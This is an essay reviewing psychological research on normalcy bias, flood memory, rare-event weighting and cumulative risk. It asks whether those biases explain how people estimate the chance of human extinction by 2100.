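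This makes sense if fear prompts people to seek information. Someone who smells jet fuel may check which staircase is clear and look for a missing colleague, while someone who has noticed only a jolt simply walks out. In its analysis of the south tower, NIST also found that a sense of immediate danger led people to seek information. However, NIST found longer delays near the top of the north tower, whereas Kuligowski and Mileti found that being on a lower floor predicted a longer delay. The second result may hold only after allowing for the worse damage higher up, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on the details of either model.

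Research on natural disasters gives more support to the idea of normalcy bias. *Evacuation from Natural Disasters* (Thompson, Garfin and Silver, 2017) reviewed 83 papers, most of them about hurricanes, and found that people who perceived a greater risk were consistently more likely to evacuate. These results are compatible with those from the tower studies, because the hurricane studies mostly measure whether people leave, while the tower studies measure when. Many people never leave before a hurricane, despite days of notice, whereas nearly everyone who could leave the towers did.

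Some people stay behind because they think a storm is less dangerous than their neighbours do. But most of these studies surveyed people after the storm, and someone who stayed and came through unharmed may remember having felt safe all along. Only one study in the review surveyed people in advance about whether they would evacuate and then checked what they did. Of its 51 participants, 68% did what they had said they would.

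People also stay for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk. Thompson and colleagues found that households with pets or disabled members were less likely to leave, and that a mandatory order moved people more than a voluntary one. (Past experience of disasters had inconsistent effects.)

The review also contains some evidence of good judgement. People in mobile homes, which storms destroy more easily, left more often than people in other homes. This shows that they could tell greater danger from less, but everyone might still have underestimated the danger. If a bias halved everyone's estimate of their own risk, people in mobile homes would still be more worried than people in brick houses.

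### Seeing other people stay calm

Latané and Darley's 1968 smoke experiment tested how the people nearby affect someone's reading of a danger, which the evidence from the towers and the storms doesn't show. Yudkowsky used the experiment to explain public calm about extinction. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat beside two passive confederates. When students sat in groups of three with no confederates, someone reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in 98% of the groups.

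Only ten students sat with confederates, so "10%" is a single person. The difference is still large, but the students' later explanations are more relevant here than the percentages. Those who hadn't reported the smoke generally said they had decided it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, not a fire. If their accounts were true, the calm of others had lowered their estimate of the danger as well as their willingness to act on it.

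The participants may only have been making excuses, since a person who has just sat for several minutes in a room full of smoke needs to explain why. While the smoke was coming in, the experimenters didn't ask anyone how likely a fire was.

### Do 80% of people have normalcy bias?

Popular writing often gives a figure for how common normalcy bias is. *Normalcy bias*, an article on the website The Survival Mom, says that, according to research, an estimated 80% of people show it in a real disaster. People who repeat the figure often credit Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a short piece of journalism that describes most people as behaving as if they had forgotten the disaster.

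The idea that people fail to recognise a disaster as it unfolds may trace back to a 1951 paper by the psychiatrist James Tyhurst, who described about three-quarters of disaster victims as stunned and bewildered. But being stunned is different from believing that nothing is wrong, and Quarantelli's later review of field studies found that the stunned state was uncommon and brief.

Other writers give 70%, which may come from NIST's finding that 70% of survivors in the north tower talked to others before leaving. But asking a colleague what has just shaken the building is sensible, and it suggests that the person has noticed something unusual. The survivors who most clearly carried on as usual were those who kept working, 3% in the north tower and 6% in the south. Even these figures don't measure the bias, since people can stop work and still think the matter trivial.

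Quarantelli wrote that disbelief is typically the first response to a warning. This supports the rough claim that most people doubt warnings at first, but it includes no percentage and isn't evidence that the doubt lasts.

### When most alarms are false

The main objection to calling delay a bias is that most alarms are false and most odd noises are harmless. Even the Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness*, which attributes delayed evacuation to normalcy bias, acknowledges that the same tendency keeps people from worrying too much about small things.

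Researchers can easily miss this benefit because they mostly study real disasters, where every delay looks like a mistake, rather than the false alarms people ignore. *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias* (Yamori, 2009) argues that the bias isn't strong when people face an alert, and that it takes shape afterwards, as they try to make sense of what happened. That would make it partly a product of hindsight. The argument is a good reason to be cautious about interviews with survivors, but it can't explain the smoke experiment, where observers watched students sit still.

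Whether delay is sensible depends partly on how often alarms are real and how long it takes to check them. Suppose that 1 fire alarm in 100 is real, and that an office worker loses 20 minutes each time she leaves. She could instead spend two minutes checking for a fire, and leave only if there is one. Over 100 alarms, leaving at once would take 2,000 minutes. Checking first would take 200 minutes, plus 20 for the real fire, so it would save her 1,780 minutes, or about 30 hours.

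In the real fire, though, she starts two minutes late. Suppose she has 40 years left, about 21 million minutes, and minds losing a minute to an alarm as much as losing one to an early death. The two policies are then equally good if the late start raises her chance of dying in a real fire by about 1 in 12,000 (1,780 divided by 21 million). If the increase is larger, she should leave at once, even though 99 in 100 alarms are false.

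In an office with sprinklers, where most fires are small, a two-minute delay may well add less risk than that. In a crowded nightclub with one exit, it could add far more. A second sign of danger also changes the answer. If she smells smoke and the probability of a fire rises to 50%, the break-even point falls to an added risk of about 1 in 1.3 million. Frequent false alarms can therefore excuse finishing an email when the bell rings, but hardly when the room is full of smoke.

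Now suppose she sees her colleagues staying put. This is evidence if they know something she doesn't. Say a colleague who has looked into an alarm stays in 90% of false alarms and 30% of real ones. Seeing one such colleague stay cuts the odds of a fire to a third, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 300. If three have looked into it separately and all stay, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,700, and checking first becomes the better choice unless the delay adds more than about 1 in 440 to her risk of death.

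But if the three are only watching one another, their calm isn't evidence, and the chance of a fire is still 1 in 100. If she mistakes them for three independent witnesses, she'll accept a delay about 27 times more dangerous than she should. The students in the smoke experiment may have made this error, since they couldn't have known that the confederates were acting on instructions.

### From a burning building to the next century

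Researchers have measured how long people take to leave, how being around passive strangers affects them, and whether those who recall feeling at risk were more likely to evacuate. These studies support a modest version of normalcy bias, in which people often find a harmless explanation for the first ambiguous signs and wait for confirmation. The claim that the same tendency makes people underestimate the chance of extinction by 2100 is based on analogy.

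The analogy has weaknesses. A person in a shaking building has only moments to interpret something she has never experienced, and if she is wrong, a few minutes of checking will usually correct her. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had months to consider their estimates and read the specialists' arguments. If they were wrong about extinction, they stayed wrong after a great deal of checking, which a theory about first impressions doesn't explain.

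A near-miss can show that a system is dangerous or that its safeguards work, and specialists and sceptics disagree about which. A defender of the specialists could argue that nuclear near-misses and laboratory accidents are early signs of catastrophe, and that outsiders explain them away as people do the first signs of a fire. Some outsiders may, but calling the sceptics' reading normalcy bias assumes that the signs are as serious as the specialists think, which is the point in dispute.

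Other people's calm is the most plausible link, because it could influence someone over years as easily as over minutes. Someone who sees no one else worrying about extinction might reasonably conclude that the danger is small, without realising that the others have concluded the same from watching her. This requires people to believe that others are calm. On AI at least, Rethink Priorities' American poll is evidence against this, because respondents slightly overestimated how alarmed others were.

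Researchers could test the analogy directly and cheaply. They could sound an unexpected alarm in a laboratory, ask participants while it is still ringing how likely a real emergency is, and compare the answers with the same participants' estimates of more distant disasters. If people who dismiss the alarm also give lower probabilities for a pandemic or a nuclear war, even after accounting for a general tendency to give low numbers, that would be some evidence for the analogy.

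Quarantelli described people's attitude to future disasters separately from their response to present ones. He wrote that most people live in the here and now, and that a disaster in their own community seems so remote and unlikely that they either never think about it or soon stop. He also pointed out that disasters are in fact very unlikely in any given place, and that this strongly reinforces the attitude.

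## Does the lack of a precedent make people discount a disaster?

Few places have had a recent disaster, so most people who think about a future one have no local example to go on. That could lower their estimates in two ways. First, an event seems unlikely when no example comes to mind, an effect known as availability. Second, people rely on their own experience, which covers too few years to include many rare events. A person who has lived by a river for 20 years without a flood may conclude that it doesn't flood.

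If people's estimates are low because they can't picture a disaster, a good disaster film should raise them. The film should make little difference if people go by what has happened to them and their neighbours.

### Floods within memory

Yudkowsky's flood-plain example comes from Kates (1962), *Hazard and choice perception in flood plain management*, which called the people who live there "very much prisoners of their experience". The floods people remember limit how large a flood they expect. A resident could still be right about how often the river rises, but if the worst flood she remembers reached her doorstep and she never considers a deeper one, she in effect gives a two-metre flood a probability of zero.

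Protection against small floods can increase flood damage overall. Yudkowsky cites 1978 research that found dams and levees made floods rarer but gave people a false sense of security. Each flood then did so much more damage that the average yearly damage rose.

Insurance records show how long the memory of a flood lasts. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied purchases of flood insurance in the US before and after large regional floods between 1990 and 2007. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person was 8% higher in the year of the flood than the year before, and 9% higher one year after the flood. The increase then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect it. The same pattern followed when a community flooded again. The federal government sets the premiums and hardly changed them after a flood, so price doesn't explain the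 pattern.

A new flood should have taught these homeowners little, because most communities had decades of flood records and a public map of the flood zones. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years. One more makes it six in 51, which raises the yearly rate from 10% to about 12%. But if a resident considers only the past ten years, their estimate might jump from 0 in 10 to 1 in 10, then drop back to zero a decade later. Gallagher found that insurance purchases fitted this second kind of reasoning better. He couldn't tell whether residents forgot old floods or moved away and were replaced by newcomers who had never seen one. Purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers matter, but counties with many new arrivals didn't react more strongly to a flood.

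People also reacted to floods they had only seen on television. Unflooded communities in the same television market as a flood increased their purchases about a third as much as flooded ones did, regardless of their distance from the flood. They reacted just as strongly when the flooded town's history was unlike their own. This favours availability over personal experience as the explanation.

The effect is modest, though. A 9% rise adds only 90 policies in a town that had 1,000. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2024) cites estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties have no insurance, so most owners evidently go without it regardless of what they remember.

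Going without insurance doesn't prove that someone underestimates the risk. Yudkowsky wrote that people refuse flood insurance even at prices far below its fair value, but Gallagher reports that most homeowners in the federal programme pay 30–40% more than their expected damage. At that price, a homeowner who knows her risk exactly and could afford the repairs might sensibly decline coverage.

People may also buy more insurance without changing their estimate of the risk. Cai and Song (2015), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?*, had farmers play an insurance game, which raised their take-up of real weather insurance by 46%. They attributed the increase to the experience of disasters in the game, not to a change in how likely the farmers thought a disaster was. Some of Gallagher's homeowners may likewise have bought insurance because a flood was on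 their minds, without changing their estimate of the chance of another.

### Being told the odds and finding them out

A parent who looks up the side effects of a common childhood vaccine may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. Her doctor knows this figure too, but has also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) suspected that people make different decisions when they learn about a risk from experience than when they read a description of it.

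They gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could press them as often as they liked, and each press showed one outcome. When they felt ready, they chose a button to play for real money, at two cents a point. The table shows how many in each group chose the first option.

| First option | Second option | Chose the first when told the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
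|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The problem most like a disaster was the choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most students who had read the odds accepted the small loss to avoid the large one, as people do when they buy insurance, but most of those who had sampled took the gamble. In all six problems, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the students who read the odds did, although the difference in the second problem could have been chance.

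The students typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total, so many of them rarely or never saw the rare outcome. Across the problems, an average of 78% saw it less often than its true odds implied. In the disaster-like problem, 12 of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with only six of the other 13. Recent outcomes also influenced choices more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

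Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that unrepresentative samples could explain these results. If so, the students chose sensibly given what they had seen, and weren't biased. Later experimenters tested this by letting people see every outcome in the set, so everyone's sample was representative. The gap persisted, so sampling error can't be the whole explanation, although it may account for much of what Hertwig and colleagues found.

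The later experiments also found that people overestimated the rare outcome when asked how likely it was, even though they gave it too little weight in their choices. Hertwig and colleagues had inferred weights from people's choices and hadn't asked them for probabilities. Their result is therefore better evidence that people who haven't experienced a disaster fail to prepare for it than that they think it unlikely.

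People who judge a rare disaster by a small sample mostly underestimate the risk, but a minority greatly overestimate it. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about an 82% chance of not occurring in 20 years. If 100 people in different towns each judged the risk only by their own 20 years, about 82 would put the yearly risk at zero, 17 at 5%, and one or two higher. Their average estimate would be about right. Nobody has lived through extinction, so there is no minority with high estimates to raise the average.

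### Overestimating rare causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* that people overestimated rare causes of death. If people discounted whatever they had rarely encountered, they should have underestimated these causes. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and told others that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups then estimated the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. The estimates in the table are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge answers.

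| Cause | Actual deaths | Estimate after hearing "50,000" | Estimate after hearing "1,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Smallpox is the closest of these to a danger without precedent, since it killed nobody in the US at the time. People still attributed dozens of deaths to it. Any mistake had to be an overestimate, though, because nobody can guess fewer than zero deaths. Estimates also depended on the starting figure people heard. Those who heard the larger one gave higher estimates for most causes, and those who heard the smaller one underestimated lightning.

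The comparison between tornadoes and lightning is more informative, because the two killed about the same number of people. Both groups thought tornadoes killed at least five times as many people as lightning. The researchers counted 36 reported tornado deaths and one reported lightning death in 184 days of a local newspaper. They also warned people that publicity and vivid memories could mislead them, but this didn't improve the answers.

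Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people make the same errors, or worse ones, about hazards that have no adequate statistics, such as genetic engineering or nuclear waste. If they were right, outsiders would probably overestimate the risk of extinction, especially from the more dramatic causes. But this was only a suspicion, and the overestimates in their data were small in absolute terms. An estimate of 88 smallpox deaths a year among about 205 million Americans puts the annual risk at roughly 1 in 2.3 million. An error of that size is far too small to explain the 5% chance of extinction that people give in surveys.

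The role of drama is also less certain than it once seemed. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 American data along with similar data from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave dramatic causes of death more than their share of attention in all three countries, but people overestimated these causes relative to undramatic ones only in the American data. In all three countries, participants gave higher estimates for causes that had killed more people they personally knew of. Pachur compared the order in which people ranked the causes, so his analysis doesn't overturn the finding that people overestimate rare causes in general, but it does weaken the idea that they do so because of what they see in the news.

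This seems to conflict with Gallagher's result that homeowners bought insurance after seeing floods on television. Both findings could hold if coverage makes people more worried without much changing their beliefs about frequency. Pachur acknowledges that the media may affect concern in ways his analysis didn't measure.

### Paying nothing or far too much

People sometimes pay a great deal to avoid a vivid but unlikely threat. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which three groups of business students about to travel to Thailand said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. The average was $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip. The whole-trip policy included the other two, so it should have been worth at least as much, but terrorists on a plane are easier to picture than terrorists at some point during a trip.

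Other people ignore small risks entirely, and both responses can appear in one experiment. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss. At most probabilities the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1%, the lowest probability they tested, the bids split into two groups, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding much more than the expected loss.

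The expected loss in that case was only four cents, hardly worth attention, so the researchers raised the possible loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%. The bids split again and stayed split through 50 rounds, so practice didn't bring people to the middle.

An average hides this kind of split. Suppose 70 people bid nothing to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40, and 30 people bid $2. The average bid is 60 cents, which is above the expected loss of 40 cents. A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that people worry too much about small risks, even though most participants ignored the risk.

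One explanation for the zeros, from *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), is that people refuse to protect themselves against a loss when its probability falls below some threshold. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) point out that standard models of choice leave this out. Because those models only inflate small probabilities, they imply that people would fully insure against sufficiently rare losses even at unfair prices, which people don't do.

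Once a risk gets someone's attention, its exact probability may hardly matter. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. When participants were given only a vague description of the probability, increasing it a thousandfold had almost no effect on what they would pay. Worry predicted payments much better than their own probability estimates did. *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002), which reports an earlier experiment, also found that whether people paid nothing or far too much was related to how concerned they were, not to how likely they thought the loss was.

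A population can therefore neglect a danger and overreact to it at the same time, because some people are thinking about it and others aren't. People can also move between these groups. A homeowner who never thinks about floods may buy insurance after one gets heavy local news coverage, then let the policy lapse a few years later. She could do both without ever having a particular probability in mind.

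### Which case does extinction resemble?

About three-quarters of the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed put the chance of extinction this century at 1% or more. Extinction should seem impossible to anyone judging only from personal experience, so most people can't be relying only on the lack of a precedent when a researcher asks them. They have heard of extinction from the news, scientists and films, and in that respect they are like the students who read the odds.

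But those students had no reason to doubt the odds they read. Nobody can supply such odds for extinction, and specialists' estimates differ widely. The tendency to give a rare event too much weight when someone describes it may not extend to a danger whose probability is disputed. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in a million may also ignore it altogether, as people seem to do with extremely unlikely losses.

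Films could make up for the missing examples, since most people can easily picture a killer robot or an approaching asteroid. Pachur's results suggest that they do so less than one might expect, because people's estimates followed deaths among those they knew rather than coverage in the media, which in his Swiss data included films and novels. But his participants were judging ordinary causes of death, and could draw on the deaths of relatives and friends. Extinction offers no such examples, so fiction may have more influence on how people judge it. This would fit the higher estimates people give in surveys that name possible causes, if the mention of an asteroid or advanced AI reminds them of a film.

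Kates's observation about flood plains suggests that people could underestimate only the disasters that are worse than any they remember. Someone who takes Covid-19 as the worst that a disease can do will expect more pandemics but never consider one that kills most of humanity. Researchers could test for this by asking people for the chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people, at least a billion, and everyone. If people's estimates dropped sharply just above the worst pandemic they remember, and more sharply than specialists' estimates did, that would be much better evidence that the lack of a precedent lowers people's estimates than anything in the existing surveys.

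Unlike a flood, human extinction would leave no survivors to remember it, so our history would contain no extinction however dangerous the past had been. This is a problem for forecasters who start from base rates as well as for people who rely on memory. The closest precedent may be the eruption of the Toba volcano around 73,000 BCE, after which, according to research that Yudkowsky cites, perhaps only a few thousand humans remained. It happened long before writing, and no memory of it survives.

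Experience may matter more after people have heard a warning. In one set of experiments, people who had been told the odds chose between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to accept the certain loss, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they preferred the gamble, although the odds hadn't changed. Similarly, someone who reads a frightening book about engineered pandemics may support precautions for a year or two and then lose interest as nothing happens, even though their estimate of the probability stays the same.

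## Do people misjudge risks that build up over many years?

A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. A buyer who thinks only about the coming year may ignore a risk that would put her off if she considered all 30. People who think about extinction one year at a time could make the same mistake, assuming that because it almost certainly won't happen this year or next, it won't happen by 2100 either. They would underestimate the risk over a century even if their estimate for each year were correct.

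### From one year to a hundred

If the chance of a disaster in one year is p, the chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − p. The chance of getting through two such years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster in n years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
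|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% |

When the total risk is small, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives nearly the right answer (10% instead of 9.5% in the first row). For larger totals, the answer is much too high, such as 200% over a century for a risk of 2% a year.

The formula can also convert a risk over many years into a yearly one. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* does this with the 2022 tournament's forecasts, spreading each one evenly over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. The specialists' 6% becomes about 0.08% a year, or 1 in 1,300, and the superforecasters' 1% becomes about 1 in 7,800, neither of which would look alarming as a forecast for next year.

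All this assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If it changes, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of each year's chance of survival. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, assumes that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen that would kill everyone, so the extinction risk from such pathogens is zero until a "time of perils" begins and constant afterwards. The starting date makes a large difference to the yearly risk. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is 0.013% a year if spread over 78 years, but 0.025% a year if confined to the last 40.

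The formula also overstates the long-run risk for someone who is unsure of the yearly risk and uses her average guess. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam is equally likely to be sound, with no chance of failing, or faulty, with a 2% chance of failing each year. Her average is 1% a year, which corresponds to 63% over a century in the table. But only a faulty dam can fail, and its chance of failing within a century is 87%, so her estimate should be half that, or about 43%. Each year without a failure is slight evidence that the dam is sound, so the total risk should rise more slowly than the formula implies.

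### Marbles, seat belts and floods

Maya Bar-Hillel, a psychologist, tested people's grasp of repeated chances in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). Tversky and Kahneman describe the bets in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another was on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, with the marble put back each time. Most people preferred the first bet, although the second is slightly more likely to win, at 52%. Most people also preferred a third bet to the first. It was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, again with the marble put back each time, and it wins only 48% of the time.

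Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people anchor on the chance of a single draw, so their estimates stay too close to 10% for "at least once in seven" and too close to 90% for "seven in a row". The same habit would make people overestimate the chance of a century without a catastrophe, which requires a hundred safe years in a row. More experience may not correct this. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that people who had seen more of the individual events gave estimates that tracked the true probabilities more closely, but still overestimated the chance that all the events would happen.

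Bar-Hillel's bets show the direction of the error better than its size, because someone who thought the 52% bet had a 49% chance would make the same choice as someone who thought it had a 15% chance.

*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) is the best-known application to everyday life. It estimated that 1 in 3.5 million car trips in the US ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of death is about 1% and of at least one disabling injury about 33%. But drivers decide whether to buckle up one trip at a time, and each safe trip without a belt reinforces the habit of not wearing one.

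They then tested the two sets of figures on 79 people, mostly students. One group saw the risks for a single trip, and 10% expected the information to change how often they wore a seat belt. The other group saw the lifetime risks, and 39% expected to wear a belt more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

The groups also received opposite advice. The first read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary" and the second that it was "quite important", so the numbers alone may have had a smaller effect. The experimenters didn't check whether participants actually wore belts in their cars. The study suggests that people hadn't been thinking about the lifetime risks, but it doesn't show that they would have guessed them wrongly, because the experimenters supplied the figures.

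Slovic and his colleagues suspected that considering a risk over a longer period helps because it raises the probability to a level that people bother with. In their earlier farm-management game, 73% of players insured against a loss with a 25% chance, but only 33% insured against a much larger loss with a 0.2% chance, although the expected loss was the same.

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found that people who were told the risk of flooding over a longer period, such as 30 years, saw more danger than people who were told the risk over one year.

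De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues, in *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, asked people to estimate the risk of a flood over a long period and to make choices about insurance. People fell into two groups, one that severely underestimated the long-run risk and one that moderately overestimated it. Those who underestimated it also took more risks in the insurance task. Telling people the long-run risk improved both their estimates and their insurance choices.

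Two simple habits would produce this split. Asked for the total risk over 30 years at 1% a year, some people may just repeat the 1%, while others multiply and say 30%, a little above the true 26%. Multiplying would cause little error for a danger as unlikely as extinction, because it is nearly exact when the total is small. But someone who thought the risk was 0.08% a year and gave the same figure for the whole period to 2100 would be too low by a factor of about 75.

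*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) found that seeing the cumulative probability of a large but unlikely loss made people more willing to pay a small, certain fee rather than risk it. The effect was just as large when participants chose repeatedly and saw the results, even though people who have seen nothing go wrong often stop paying attention to odds they were told earlier. The paper reports six experiments, each of which had between 1,200 and 2,900 participants, according to Chicago Booth.

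But people responded less to the size of the probability when it covered a longer period. This is partly sensible, since a 26% chance over 200 years is only 0.15% a year, while 26% over 30 years is 1% a year. It also means a forecast for 2100 may influence people less than a flood risk of the same size over the life of their mortgage.

### A game that ends when you lose

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment in which players can't recover from a loss, unlike a flooded homeowner, who can repair the house and buy insurance next time. Participants play 100 rounds for money, and each round has a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which makes them lose the whole bonus earned so far and prevents them from earning any more. Before each draw, they can spend some of their earnings on safety, and every £0.02 halves the risk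 in that round.

A player who spent nothing would almost certainly lose everything. Even if every round had the lowest risk, the chance of surviving all 100 would be only 8%.

Spending also reduces the risk by more in riskier rounds. The first £0.02 removes five percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.25 from a 2.5% risk. Spending £0.04 halves a 10% risk twice, to 2.5%, and from there the player faces the same problem as in a 2.5% round. She should therefore spend about £0.04 more on the riskier round at any given stage of the game. The best amount also changes during the game, as the bonus she could lose grows and fewer rounds remain.

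The researchers calculated the best investment for every choice and compared it with what people did. Participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and didn't adjust properly as the game went on. They went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. They probably understood what they could lose. An earlier experiment, *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, compared a version in which extinction only stopped future earnings with one in which it also wiped out past earnings, and people seemed to understand the difference.

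*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* found a similar error among 2,072 participants, who divided resources among several dangers that humanity had to survive. They responded sensibly to how much each risk could be reduced, but gave too little to the deadlier ones, where the same improvement helps more. For example, if the chances of surviving two dangers are 90% and 50%, the chance of surviving both is 45%. Raising the 90% to 100% lifts the total to 50%, but raising the 50% to 60% lifts it to 54%.

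These players knew the probabilities, so their mistakes were in how they responded to the risk. They overspent on small risks, which doesn't fit the claim that people ignore unlikely disasters. But those small risks were 2.5% a round, about 30 times the yearly risk implied by the specialists' 6%, and people who spend too much on a 2.5% risk could still ignore a much smaller one.

### Fifty, one hundred and five hundred years

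In surveys about extinction, people estimate the total risk over a period without being given a yearly risk to start from. If they neglect how risk builds up, their estimates should rise too little as the period gets longer.

*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a survey of 395 Americans recruited online in July 2018. They typed in their estimates of the percentage chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, answering the three questions in random order.

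| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Constant risk that matches the 50-year answer | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Constant risk that matches the 500-year answer | 2.2% | 4.4% | 20% |

The other two answers are at least twice as high as the 50-year answer implies they should be, which is the opposite of neglect. Some people may have expected technology to make later decades more dangerous, in which case their answers would be consistent.

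Judged against the 500-year answer, though, the 100-year answer is about right and the 50-year answer is only about one percentage point too low. Rounding could explain the whole discrepancy, since 34% of people typed 0% for 50 years and 19% typed 1%, while only 5% chose anything in between. Answers in this range are also very unstable. When Spencer Greenberg asked about the next 50 years in 2017, two samples of more than 200 people who saw the same wording gave medians of 1% and 0.00001%.

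The means point the other way, but they are a less fair test than the medians. The mean answers were 8% for 50 years, 16% for 100 and 29% for 500. A constant risk that gave 8% for 50 years would give 15% for 100 and 57% for 500, so by this measure people's answers for 500 years were far too low. But a mean combines the answers of people with different views, so it rises more slowly than the formula even if each person applies the formula perfectly, for the same reason as the engineer's estimate for the dam. The median avoids this problem because, if each person assumed a constant risk, the person with the middle answer for 50 years would also have the middle answer for 500.

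People seem to have been unsure of their exact estimates. Their median confidence in the 50-year answer was 80 out of 100, yet 49 of them volunteered afterwards that they rarely or never thought about extinction. They may have been confident that extinction was unlikely, but not in the specific number they typed. Answering all three questions may also have made people more consistent, because someone who has just typed 5% for 100 years can see that the number for 500 years should be higher. The questions came in random order, so comparing only each person's first answer would show how much this mattered.

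Asking about a longer period may not change people's priorities much, even if it raises their estimates of extinction risk. Those estimates correlated only weakly with how much priority people wanted the government to give to preventing extinction (0.18 or 0.19, whichever period they were judging).

### Nuclear war by 2030 and by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 478 members of the public similar questions in 2022 and got the opposite result. It asked how likely nuclear weapons were to cause extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, and how likely they were to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The last column of the table extends the 2030 answer to 2100, assuming a constant yearly risk and counting 8 years to the end of 2030 and 78 to the end of 2100.

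| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2100 at a constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Public | 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Extinction | Nuclear specialists | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% | 0.2% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| Over 10% killed | Public | 4% | 6% | 10% | 33% |
| Over 10% killed | Nuclear specialists | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 9% |
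| Over 10% killed | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 5% |

The public's answers for extinction rise much too slowly for a constant risk, and don't rise at all between 2030 and 2050. They aren't contradictory, because probability theory requires only that the figure for a longer period be no lower. Someone could defend 1% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 by saying there is a 2% chance that the nuclear powers are hopelessly reckless, and no danger otherwise. Extinction would then have to be as likely as not by 2030 and almost certain by 2100 if they are reckless, and probably few people believe that.

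Rounding is a better explanation here as well. In both surveys the median for the shortest period was 1%, but the later answers imply that it should have been about 2% in the 2018 survey and 0.2% in this one. If people answer 1% for anything that seems very unlikely, their first answer will be too low in the 2018 survey, so later answers will seem to rise too fast, and too high in this one, so later answers will seem to rise too slowly.

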